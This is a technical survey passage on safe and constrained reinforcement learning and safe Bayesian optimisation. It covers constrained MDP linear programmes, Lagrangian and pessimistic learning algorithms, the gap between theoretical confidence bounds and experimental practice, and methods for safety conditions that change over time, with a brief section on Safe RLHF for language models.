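Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference for limits on expected totals. When the transition model is known, a problem with such limits becomes a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently even with many thousands of variables.

The programme chooses how often the system takes each action in each state, instead of choosing a policy directly. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. Each of the m criteria has a cost c_i(s, a) and a limit d_i, and p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The problem is then:

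maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

Σ ρ(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, m,

Σ_a ρ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a) for every state s′,

ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equations in the third line keep the frequencies consistent by letting the agent act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the policy recovered from the solution takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s, a′). If the agent never reaches s, any action will do. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) uses a similar programme for long-run averages, where ρ is the share of time spent on each state and action.

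In this form, extra criteria add little computation. With 1,000 patient conditions and 20 settings, the programme has 20,000 unknowns and 1,000 balance equations, and each new criterion adds one inequality.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

Suppose policy A has an expected reward of 10 and harms the patient in 10 per cent of runs, while policy B has an expected reward of 4 and never harms the patient. The probability of harm must not exceed 5 per cent. If p is the probability of choosing A, the problem is to maximise 10p + 4(1 − p) subject to 0.1p ≤ 0.05. The solution is p = 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 7. Without randomisation, only B would meet the limit, and the expected reward would be 4.

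An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) cites Altman for the fact that constraints can make randomising optimal. The linear programme for a constrained MDP has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than it has balance equations (one per state) and limits. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, so the number left over for second choices is at most the number of limits. With three limits, the agent needs to randomise in at most three states.

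The coin toss satisfies the 5 per cent limit, but every run of A carries a 10 per cent risk. If a clinic treats 1,000 patients this way, about 500 receive A and about 50 of them come to harm. The 5 per cent figure is a patient's risk before the coin lands, and neither treatment itself carries that risk.

In the earlier example with two routes home, suppose that crossing either threshold has a cost of 1, and that the expected cost for each criterion may be at most 0.5. A patient in x can then go home by choosing p or q with a fair coin toss. This meets both limits on expected cost, although every journey crosses one of the thresholds.

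A limit on expected harm can also shift risk from one group of patients to another. Suppose that half the patients gain 10 from A, as before, and the other half gain 12, with the same 10 per cent risk of harm. The best plan gives A to everyone in the second group and to nobody in the first. The average risk is 5 per cent, but it falls entirely on the second group. If the second group made up 80 per cent of patients, each of its members would receive A with probability 0.625, so a patient's treatment would depend on who else came to the clinic. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but with groups of equal size it would lower the average reward from 8 to 7.5.

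### Putting a price on harm

A Lagrangian method solves the same problem by giving each cost a price λ_i. For fixed prices, it solves an ordinary MDP with the reward

r(s, a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s, a).

If the resulting policy exceeds a limit, the method raises that price, and if the policy stays well below the limit, it lowers the price, though never below zero. The linear programme contains these prices too. Its dual, a second programme with the same optimal value, chooses prices and state values W(s) that

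minimise Σ_s p₀(s) W(s) + Σ_i λ_i d_i

subject to W(s) ≥ r(s, a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every s and a.

In the example with A and B, the optimal Lagrange multiplier is 60, which makes A worth 10 − 60 × 0.1 = 4, the same as B. The multiplier is also the rate at which the expected reward rises as the limit is loosened. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 per cent lets A's share rise to 0.6 and increases the expected reward from 7 to 7.6.

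The method chooses A when the penalty is below 60 and B when it is above 60. A method that keeps adjusting the penalty may therefore swing between the two and never settle on the mixture. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, point out that such swings occur in practice and that a common way of counting violations, which adds up the differences from the limit, hides them. A learner that alternates between A and B exceeds the limit by 5 percentage points in one episode and stays 5 points below it in the next, so the sum is zero. Yu and colleagues prefer to count only the excesses.

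Even under this stricter count, a learner that alternates between A and B violates the limit in every second episode, while one that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin before each episode never violates it, although patients receive A equally often in both cases.

### Averages, certainties and remaining budgets

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares seven common types of constraint. Four limit an expectation or a probability over a run, and three require the limit to hold with probability 1. The stricter three usually give more safety and less reward. Which type to use depends on the application, according to the survey.

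The survey also tries to reduce the seven types to two general ones, both applied at each step with a threshold that can change over time. Like MASE, the conversion uses the remaining budget as the threshold for the next step. This works if the threshold depends on the cost the agent has already incurred, but not if the thresholds are fixed in advance. Suppose that the total cost over two steps may be at most 1. One policy costs 1 and then 0, and another costs 0 and then 1. Fixed thresholds that permit both policies must allow a cost of 1 at each step, so they also permit a policy with a total cost of 2.

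To enforce a limit on the total cost in every run, the agent has to include its remaining budget for each criterion in the state. With three criteria and ten budget levels for each, a problem with 1,000 patient conditions grows to a million states. Limiting the expected total cost adds only one constraint per criterion to the linear programme, which helps to explain why expected limits are popular.

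The survey considers per-step limits easier to work with than cumulative ones, both in theory and in practice, whereas *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* rates them as significantly harder. Both views are defensible, because a per-step limit is easier to check, with no totals to track over time, but may leave the agent with no permissible action. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, add that such a limit can be too strict. For example, a drone can safely use a lot of energy for a moment as long as it doesn't drain its battery.

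The choice of limit also affects which algorithms have been proved safe during training. Of the surveyed algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost, only DOPE has such a guarantee. Nearly all those listed for per-step limits that must hold with certainty have one.

### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

DOPE belongs to a family of algorithms that learn the transition model, rewards and costs while keeping every episode's expected cost within the budget. They start from a baseline policy known to cost less than the budget. Before each episode, wherever they have little data, they raise their reward estimates to encourage exploration and their cost estimates to keep the agent safe. They then solve a linear programme with the adjusted estimates.

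In the example, suppose B is the baseline. The learner estimates A's risk of harm at 10 per cent, give or take 10 percentage points. It must plan as though the risk were 20 per cent, so it can choose A with probability at most 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, for an expected reward of 5.5. Once more data cut the uncertainty to 2 points, it can choose A with probability 0.42 and earn 6.5. The probability of choosing A approaches one half as the uncertainty disappears, and the true overall risk never exceeds 5 per cent.

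Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm of this kind, OptPess-LP, can avoid violations without learning much more slowly. They measure learning by regret, the total shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy. In the table, K is the number of episodes, H the number of steps in each, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The slack b is the budget minus the baseline's expected cost. The rates omit constants and logarithms.

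| Algorithm | Regret | Total excess cost | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) | Nothing |
| OptPess-LP | H³S√(SAK)/b | None | A baseline policy and its expected cost |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/b | None | The same |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S√(AK)/b | None | The same |

Because regret grows with √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The guarantee of no excess cost holds with high probability for all episodes at once. Dividing by b means that learning is slow when the baseline is close to the limit, because the agent has little room to try anything else.

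The rates are a poor guide to how the algorithms behave in practice. For *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented OptPess-LP and called its performance "singularly bad" because it kept choosing the baseline for long stretches. The algorithm runs only the baseline until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost has fallen to the midpoint between the budget and the true cost. For a problem with ten states, five actions, ten steps per episode, a slack of 2, δ = 0.05 and a planned total of 100 million episodes, a calculation from the algorithm's formulas shows that this takes about 33 million episodes, even if the baseline visits the same states every time.

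Bura and colleagues kept the pessimism about cost but made DOPE optimistic about the transition model as well as the reward. In their simulations, DOPE easily outperformed the earlier methods. Yu and colleagues then tightened the estimates in DOPE+. They also noticed that one of DOPE's penalties could grow as data accumulated, which its proof doesn't allow, and suggested a replacement. Even without any constraint, no algorithm can have regret below the order of H^1.5 √(SAK). The regret bound for DOPE+ is within a factor of √S of this limit when the slack is proportional to H.

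But these bounds are too loose to be useful for treating patients. With 1,000 conditions, 20 settings, 30 sessions and a slack of 0.25 painful sessions, the DOPE+ rate guarantees nothing until K exceeds about 8.6 trillion, even if the omitted constants are no larger than 1. Each episode is a new course of treatment, so K is the number of patients, and the theorem assumes that they all respond by the same rules.

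Kitamura and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of states for systems whose transitions are linear in d known features. Their algorithm's regret grows as √(d⁵H⁸K)/b, again without violations. The algorithm uses the baseline only while its estimate of the baseline's cost is still too uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically with K. It is still unknown whether the regret has to grow as 1/b when K is large.

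### When nobody has a safe baseline

Liu and colleagues also consider the case in which a safe policy exists but nobody knows one. Their second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, uses a Lagrangian method with a budget that starts too strict and gradually relaxes. It keeps the total violation below a constant, however many episodes follow. But cautious episodes cancel harmful ones in this total, so the constant does not limit how many patients are treated above the budget.

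The theorems for OptPess-LP, DOPE, DOPE+ and Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm cover one budget. With several, a single baseline has to stay below all of them. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves that there are no violations under several budgets by mixing each new policy with a safe one. If the new policy might cost w_i on criterion i, the safe policy costs β_i and the budget is α_i, then the safe policy needs a probability of at least

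(w_i − α_i)/(w_i − β_i)

for every criterion that the new policy might violate. Suppose that a new policy might cause 0.8 painful sessions, against 0.2 for the safe one and a budget of 0.5. It might also cause 2 exhausting sessions, against 1 for the safe policy and a budget of 1.8. Pain requires the safe policy at least half the time, and exhaustion only a fifth of the time. The algorithm has to choose the safe policy half the time, so the criterion with the least room sets the pace of learning for all of them.

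### Weighted sums and Pareto methods

A simpler alternative is to multiply each cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward. This leaves an ordinary MDP, which always has a solution. Any standard algorithm can find one, and the policy doesn't need to randomise. This approach makes sense when the criteria share a unit, as when a factory adds the cost of electricity to the cost of wear on a machine.

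The formula is the same as in a Lagrangian method, but a person chooses the weights and nothing adjusts them to meet a limit. In the example, a weight of 59 on harm leads to policy A and a 10 per cent risk, while a weight of 61 leads to policy B and no risk. The person would already have to know the rewards and risks to know which weight keeps the risk below 5 per cent.

A weighted sum can also fail to select a policy that people would want. Suppose policy C earns 6.5 with a 5 per cent risk of harm. A scores higher than C at weights below 60, and B does at weights above 60, so no weight selects C. The linear programme does not select it either, because a coin toss between A and B earns 7 at the same average risk. Yet a clinician who refuses to give any patient a 10 per cent risk would choose C.

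Pareto methods leave that decision to people. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy is better on one criterion without being worse on another. Among policies that don't randomise, A, B and C all qualify, and a patient could choose between them. This is attractive in medicine, where patients differ in how much discomfort they will accept for a stronger grip. But the number of options grows quickly. Considering ten possible limits on each of four criteria means solving 10,000 programmes.

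The harder problem is that someone has to learn how harmful A is before it can appear on the list, and learning this by trial harms people. Pareto methods therefore suit planning with a known model better than exploration. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two by exploring before anyone has stated a preference between the objectives. Under one of its theorems, an initial estimation phase may violate the safety limit by a bounded total amount, but later exploration does not, and the final policy is safe.

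The stimulator's settings should first meet a per-step threshold for pain and a budget for expected battery use. Weights or a Pareto list can then be used to choose among the remaining settings.

### Helpful and harmless language models

Researchers also use constrained methods to train language models to give helpful answers without giving harmful ones. The survey of constraint formulations describes Safe RLHF, which Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2023, as a representative approach. People compare pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. One model learns to predict reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns to predict cost from the harmlessness comparisons. A Lagrangian method then trains the language model to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit.

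In 2024 Wachi and colleagues proposed doing this in two steps, in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model π₀. For a price λ on cost c, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) = [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] × exp(−λc(y)/β).

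The part in square brackets is, up to a constant, the best policy for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first and then adjust the result for harmlessness.

Both methods limit the expected cost predicted by a learned model. Unlike SafeMDP, which forbids unsafe steps, they don't forbid harmful answers during training, and the limit doesn't apply to each individual answer afterwards. In Safe RLHF, harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. If 95 per cent of answers cost −1 and the other 5 per cent are seriously harmful and cost 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero.

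## 2022–2026: Whether the statistical guarantees hold in practice

The safety proofs for SafeOpt, StageOpt, SafeMDP, GoOSE and SNO-MDP all require the confidence intervals to contain the true safety function at every state and every step. Whether they do depends on the multiplier β. The formula for β in the theorems depends on the amount of data and on B, an assumed bound on the safety function's unobservable RKHS norm, but β is usually a small constant in the experiments instead.

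### How far apart proof and experiment are

Turchetta and colleagues' theorem for SafeMDP sets β_t = 2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ), and its intervals extend √β_t standard deviations each way. With B = 1, γ = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.1, β is about 989,000, which gives 994 standard deviations. If a rover had just measured a square's height with a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres, the interval would reach 75 metres above and below the reading. The Mars experiment instead used a constant β of 2, which gives 1.4 standard deviations.

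Turchetta and colleagues chose that constant for safety per step and did not claim that the theorem covers it. They note that each step beyond the known safe set uses up part of the run's "probability budget" for failure. Under the model, a move whose lower bound lies exactly at the threshold has a 7.9 per cent chance of being unsafe. With ten such moves and independent risks, the chance that at least one is unsafe would be 56 per cent. The rover's real risk was probably much lower, because many of its moves crossed fairly flat ground, far from the limit.

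Covering the whole run takes only about 3.6 standard deviations, not 994, if a total risk of 0.1 is split evenly over the 525 uncertain moves. The theorem's figure is larger partly because the proof uses generous constants and partly because its guarantee is stronger. A margin of 3.6 limits the risk to 0.1 on average over functions drawn from the GP, whereas the theorem covers every function within the norm bound.

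Per-step safety can also be a very weak requirement. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts a setting if the upper end of its confidence interval is above the safety threshold. With β = 1, a setting that barely qualifies has a 16 per cent chance of being safe. The method is meant for problems in which a fair share of randomly chosen settings are safe, and its theory bounds the total violation but does not rule out individual violations.

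### A tighter formula and its missing condition

StageOpt (Sui and colleagues) and SNO-MDP (Wachi and Sui) use a later and much tighter formula, in which β is B plus a term for the noise and the information in the data. With σ = 0.1 and the other values as before, β is 1.52. B accounts for 1 of that 1.52, so a mistake in B matters much more than in SafeMDP's formula. If the true norm were 5, β would have to be about 5.5. StageOpt's intervals extend β standard deviations, while SNO-MDP's extend √β, or 1.2. Both papers cite the same theorem, which supports only StageOpt's wider intervals.

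Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, state that the theorem StageOpt relies on requires the Gaussian process calculation to assume a noise variance of at least 1. StageOpt's calculation uses the actual noise variance, which was 0.0025 in its simulations, so they did not meet this requirement.

Suppose, for example, that there is one reading, at a setting where the true value is 0 and the prior variance is 1. The noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.1. Then β is 1.33, and the interval at that setting misses the true value whenever the noise exceeds 1.34 standard deviations in either direction. This happens 18 per cent of the time, although StageOpt's lemma allows at most 10 per cent for all settings and steps together. A larger B would make the interval wide enough to hide the error in this example.

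Fiedler and colleagues recommend a bound that also works for small noise variances. It replaces γ, which describes the most informative readings possible, with a quantity calculated from the settings actually tried. SafeOpt with this bound, which they call Real-β-SafeOpt, still needs B.

| Source of the interval | Standard deviations each way |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP, theorem | 994 |
| SafeMDP, experiment | 1.4 |
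| StageOpt, formula | 1.5 |
| SNO-MDP, formula | 1.2 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt | At most 6.0 |

### What happens when β or B is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that took β from the theory. Earlier experiments had set it to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested whether intervals with β = 2 contain the true function. They generated 100 functions of norm 10 and, for each, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings. On average, the function fell outside the intervals at some point in 27 per cent of the data sets.

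The rate varied widely between functions, probably because all the readings came from one quarter of the range. Far from the readings, the interval is roughly −2 to 2, but a function of norm 10 can take values well outside it.

A function can leave its confidence interval without causing an accident, so the paper also tested SafeOpt itself on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. The versions that calculate β from B were set to allow a 1 per cent probability of failure. Final performance was measured on a scale from 0 per cent at the safety threshold to 100 per cent at the best setting.

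| Version of SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below 1 per cent, but the theorem's limit applies to each function separately, and the worst function exceeds it by a factor of 13. With the correct B, none of the million runs was unsafe, but nearly a third never got beyond their starting point. Choosing a very high B as a precaution therefore makes the method ineffective.

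The stimulation example has the same problem. After a comfort reading of 1.5 at 2.0 mA, the prediction at 2.5 mA was 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.48. Any β above 2.7 rules out 2.5 mA.

### Why readings cannot reveal B

Suppose the clinician measures a comfort of 1.5 at 2.0 mA and 1.2 at 2.5 mA. Ignoring noise, the smoothest function through both points has norm 1.5 under the kernel used earlier. The readings also fit a function that dips to −1, well below the pain threshold, at 2.25 mA, though such a function needs a norm of about 54. A bound of B = 2 rules out the dip, but the clinician can't confirm from any readings that B is large enough, only discover that it is too small.

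Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a system into an upper bound. One description, for example, treats the norm as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. This helps explain the norm, but a clinician could not use it to calculate a number. The clinician also cannot find the bound B by trial and error, because the trials with a bad value would be the harmful ones.

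The kernel poses a similar problem. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) states that the safety guarantee depends in practice on the choice of kernel and the calibration of its settings. If the assumed length scale is too long, the true function may lie outside the kernel's function space, and then no norm bound B is large enough.

Fiedler and colleagues tested a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe behaviour in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case. Even the lower figure is more than nine times the permitted rate. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

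### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO (for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization"), keeps the GP out of the safety decision. Suppose that the error of a reading never exceeds E. After a reading y at x, LoSBO adds every setting x′ with

y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the lower end of the interval. With a reading of 1.5 at 2.0 mA, E = 0.2 and L = 2 per milliampere, everything up to 2.65 mA is safe. This is certain if L and E are right. The GP only decides which safe setting to try next, so a badly chosen β can waste trials without making any of them unsafe.

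In the tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018 per cent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90 per cent. Fiedler and colleagues also adapted it to search continuous spaces without a grid and tested that version on functions of up to ten variables.

There were no unsafe runs because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, added 10 per cent, and generated noise with a known limit. A clinician knows neither L nor the noise limit. If comfort can really fall by 4 points per milliampere, it could be as low as −1.3 at 2.65 mA.

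Normally distributed noise has no upper limit either. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading is too high by more than 0.2 about 2.3 per cent of the time, so the chance of at least one such reading in a hundred is about 90 per cent. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to do so in unusual cases.

They still prefer these assumptions because people can interpret them. A clinician can at least discuss how quickly comfort might fall as amplitude rises, whereas an RKHS norm corresponds to nothing in clinical experience.

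### Estimating B, or doing without it

Others have tried to estimate B from the readings. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) does this separately for different regions, so that irregularity in one part of the function does not force wide intervals everywhere. The method was tested in simulation and on hardware. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. It also argues that LoSBO's limits on slope and noise are unknown too, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm.

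But the example of the hidden dip applies to every such estimate. Some assumption has to connect the function's behaviour at the readings with its behaviour between them, and that assumption cannot be tested from the readings. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) uses the fact that interpolation improves unusually fast for functions smoother than the kernel requires, but the user again has to assume this extra smoothness.

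Fiedler and colleagues also point out that estimating L requires trials, and those trials must be safe before the estimate exists. The same difficulty applies to B.

Two other papers remove different assumptions but keep the norm bound B. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) drops the separate Lipschitz constant, because the norm bound already limits how much a function can change between two settings. With B = 2 and the kernel used earlier, comfort can fall by at most 0.97 between 2.0 and 2.5 mA. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many kinds of noise, provided they can be sampled, but assumes the exact norm is known.

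An algorithm can do without both B and L if some harm is acceptable. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, which keeps the rate of unsafe trials below a chosen limit whatever the safety function looks like. It uses online conformal prediction to become more cautious after errors and less cautious after successes. A limit of 5 per cent, or five harmful trials in a hundred, may be acceptable when the harm is a robot falling onto a mat, but it is hardly acceptable when the harm is to a patient.

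In September 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* still described the bounds behind SafeOpt as often conservative and dependent on a norm bound and a correct kernel. It also called finding an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant "not trivial". Fiedler and colleagues conclude from their tests and the successful applications that in practice these algorithms produce "cautious" behaviour rather than guaranteed safety.

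### When an error removes the way back

A wrong certificate, like an outdated one, can do more damage in an MDP than in the static case, where the next trial can start from a setting known to be safe. In the line of five states, suppose that state 5 leads back to state 1 and is harmful, but a faulty interval certifies it as safe. SafeMDP then admits state 4, because the agent appears to have a safe way back through state 5 to state 1. The interval at state 4 may be correct, but the agent's only move from there is to state 5.

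Every state on the way back has to be safe, so per-step safety is not enough. If a route passes through twenty states, each with an independent 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe, the route has a 37 per cent chance of including an unsafe state. In practice, errors at neighbouring states tend to occur together, for example because the length scale is wrong for the whole area. This lowers the risk for a single route, but when one route fails, nearby alternatives are likely to fail too.

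Methods that learn the transition model face the same problem, since SafeMPC and ActSafe also rely on intervals for their predictions. In the example of the pole with corrections, an error of up to 1 degree in the predicted disturbance grew to 1.96 degrees after three steps. If the error can actually reach 2 degrees, the final tilt can be off by 3.9 degrees, so a plan that aims for upright may miss the terminal set of 3 degrees, where the backup controller is known to work.

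SAFE-BOCP's guarantee is also less useful here because it limits the long-run rate of harm, which assumes that trials can continue after each failure. LoSBO's rule is more promising and could replace SafeMDP's threshold test, with the reachability and returnability tests unchanged. If L and E were correct and the safety function did not change, every certificate on the way back would be correct simultaneously. However, SafeMDP's proof of full exploration would no longer apply, and Fiedler and colleagues tested LoSBO only in the static setting.

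## 2016–2026: When the system's response itself changes

The guarantees described so far hold for a system whose rules stay the same while the agent learns. If the safety function changes, SafeOpt, StageOpt and SafeMDP keep certifying options as safe after they have become harmful, because they intersect each new confidence interval with the earlier ones.

Dropping the intersection is of limited help because the Gaussian process still gives old and new readings equal weight. Suppose the clinician has taken ten comfort readings of 1.0 at one setting. The prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, the threshold is 0 and the intervals extend two standard deviations each way. The patient's tolerance then changes, and comfort at that setting drops to −0.5. The lower bound is still 0.80 after the first harmful reading, and it falls below zero only after 18 of them.

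### Certificates that expire

The repair is a kernel that depends on time as well as on the setting, for example

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = k(x, x′) × 0.95^(|t − t′|/2).

The older a reading is, the less information it now gives about the present. Suppose the clinician takes a single reading of 1.0 and does not test the setting again. After Δ steps, the correlation with the present value is c = 0.95^(Δ/2), so the prediction has mean c/1.01 and variance 1 − c²/1.01.

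| Steps since the reading | Correlation | Predicted mean | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.51 |

The certificate expires after four steps unless the clinician tests the setting again. The predicted comfort has hardly fallen by then, but its uncertainty has grown too large. With the same kernel, predictions also respond much faster to a low reading. If the ten earlier readings came from ten successive steps, a single reading of −0.5 would lower the predicted mean to about −0.3.

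Certificates expire, even for the safe seed, so settings must be retested constantly. If readings at one setting gave no information about any other, one test per step could keep only four settings certified. Settings near the threshold are even harder to keep certified, since a setting with a reading of 0.5 loses its certificate after a single step.

The rate of decay is also an assumption. With 0.99 instead of 0.95, the certificate in the table would last 21 steps. Readings from a quiet period cannot show which rate is right, because the system may change faster later.

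### Optimising while the safe region moves

Researchers had used temporal kernels since 2016 for optimisation without safety limits. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) added one to SafeOpt in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, also uses a bound L_t on how much any safety function can change between step t and the next.

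1. Widen the previous interval at every setting by L_{t−1} at both ends, and intersect the result with the new interval from the GP.
2. Certify a setting x′ if, for every safety function, some x in the previous safe set satisfies ℓ(x) − L d(x, x′) − L_t ≥ 0.
3. If no setting qualifies, stop. Otherwise choose the next trial as SafeOpt does.

Widening the old interval makes the intersection valid again and can also prolong a certificate. If L_t is 0.1, the lower bound of 0.79 in the table falls by at most 0.1 per step, so the setting stays certified for six steps instead of four.

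Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in the safe set is safe at every step. They assume only that the seed's safety values are positive, but the proof needs them to be at least L_0, because the algorithm starts their intervals there. The formula for β is the same as StageOpt's, so Fiedler and colleagues' objection about small noise variances applies here too.

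The guarantee about benefit is much weaker. It applies only once the system has stopped changing, and it compares the result with the best setting reachable with an extra safety margin equal to the sum of all the L_t. If comfort may change by 0.1 per session over 100 sessions, that margin is 10 points, so on a ten-point comfort scale the comparison would include hardly any settings beyond the seed.

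In a synthetic test, the safe region was a disc of radius 1 that moved one unit away and back every 50 steps. The only seed lay outside the disc for part of each cycle. SafeOpt kept treating the seed as safe, while TVSafeOpt dropped it in time and also had a 77.3 per cent smaller shortfall from the optimal reward. The test details include no Lipschitz constants, which suggests that the test used a simplified version that certifies settings from the GP interval alone. The theorem does not cover that version.

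The second test simulated a station with three gas compressors, whose demand, pressure and wear changed over time. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they still contained some, whereas the theorem describes safe sets with none. They also covered 40 per cent less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's total shortfall in performance was 74.9 per cent larger. The simulated wear followed recorded data, so the algorithm's choices could not change how fast the compressors wore, although they would in a real station.

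Another approach is to watch for signs of change instead of assuming how fast it happens. The algorithm in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) compares each new reading with its prediction and resets if they differ by more than a threshold. Li and colleagues describe the reset as a restart from a backup policy and warn that the trigger may not fire reliably during a change. For example, if comfort at a setting is 0.2 and the trigger needs a deviation of 0.3, comfort can fall below zero without causing a reset. Even a sensitive trigger reacts only after a trial, which may already have caused harm. The backup policy must also have stayed safe through the change that triggered the reset.

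Contextual safe optimisation, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used for a drone's flying speed, handles change that depends on a measurable context, such as battery level. Li and colleagues point out that its theory treats every context value as a separate problem with its own initial safe set, and guarantees good results only if each value comes up often. This is reasonable for the drone, whose battery is at half charge many times, but it does not work when the context is time, because no date comes up twice.

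### A way forward instead of a way back

An agent exploring an MDP may lose its safe route back. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) considers a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where sunlit ground can fall into shadow within hours. SafeMDP requires a path back to the earlier safe set, but that set may be in shadow by the time the rover arrives.

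Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, keeps a separate interval for each state at each time, so it can intersect intervals without carrying an old certificate forward. It also changes the return condition. A state qualifies at time t only if one move (or staying put) leads to a state that will be safe at time t + 1. That future safe set is not yet known, so the algorithm uses a cautious substitute, which contains every state s for which some s′ in the safe set at time t − 1 satisfies

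ℓ(s′) − L_s d(s, s′) − 2L_t ≥ h.

Here L_s limits change over distance, and L_t limits change over one time step. There are two time steps between t − 1 and t + 1.

This test covers only the next move, whereas SafeMDP checks the whole route home. Suppose the rover can enter a patch of light that will last for two more steps, with darkness all around. The patch passes the test, but the rover soon runs out of safe moves. ST-SafeMDP makes this less likely by preferring states with high predicted safety values, but the theorem covers only the states the algorithm selects and does not guarantee that there will always be one to select.

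In 100 runs on random grids, ST-SafeMDP had no failures. A version that ignored time failed in 36 runs, and one whose kernel treated the effects of place and time as additive failed in 25. In a simulation with real lunar images covering about 15 days, ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions, compared with 17 for the version that ignored time, but it identified only 24 per cent of the safe states. As in the SafeMDP experiment, β was fixed at 2 rather than set to the value from the theorem. The light changed in the same way regardless of where the rover went.

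### Limits that drift from episode to episode

In *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, Ding and Lavaei (2022) extend the classical constrained MDP by letting the rewards, the constrained quantity and the transition model all change between episodes. They assume a known upper bound B on the total change, including how much the best policy shifts. Their algorithm uses a Lagrangian method and restarts its estimates at regular intervals, which limits how long old data can affect them.

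For finite state spaces, if in every episode some policy can meet the limit with a fixed margin, both the lost reward and the total violation over M episodes grow at most in proportion to M^(2/3) B^(1/3). With B fixed, eight times as many episodes halve the bound on the average violation. But if the system drifts steadily, B grows in proportion to M, and so does the bound on the total violation, so the average need not fall. Cautious episodes also offset harmful ones in the total. Ding and Lavaei explain that the agent may not be able to meet an unknown, changing limit in every episode. They give supply and energy systems as examples where long-run balance is enough.

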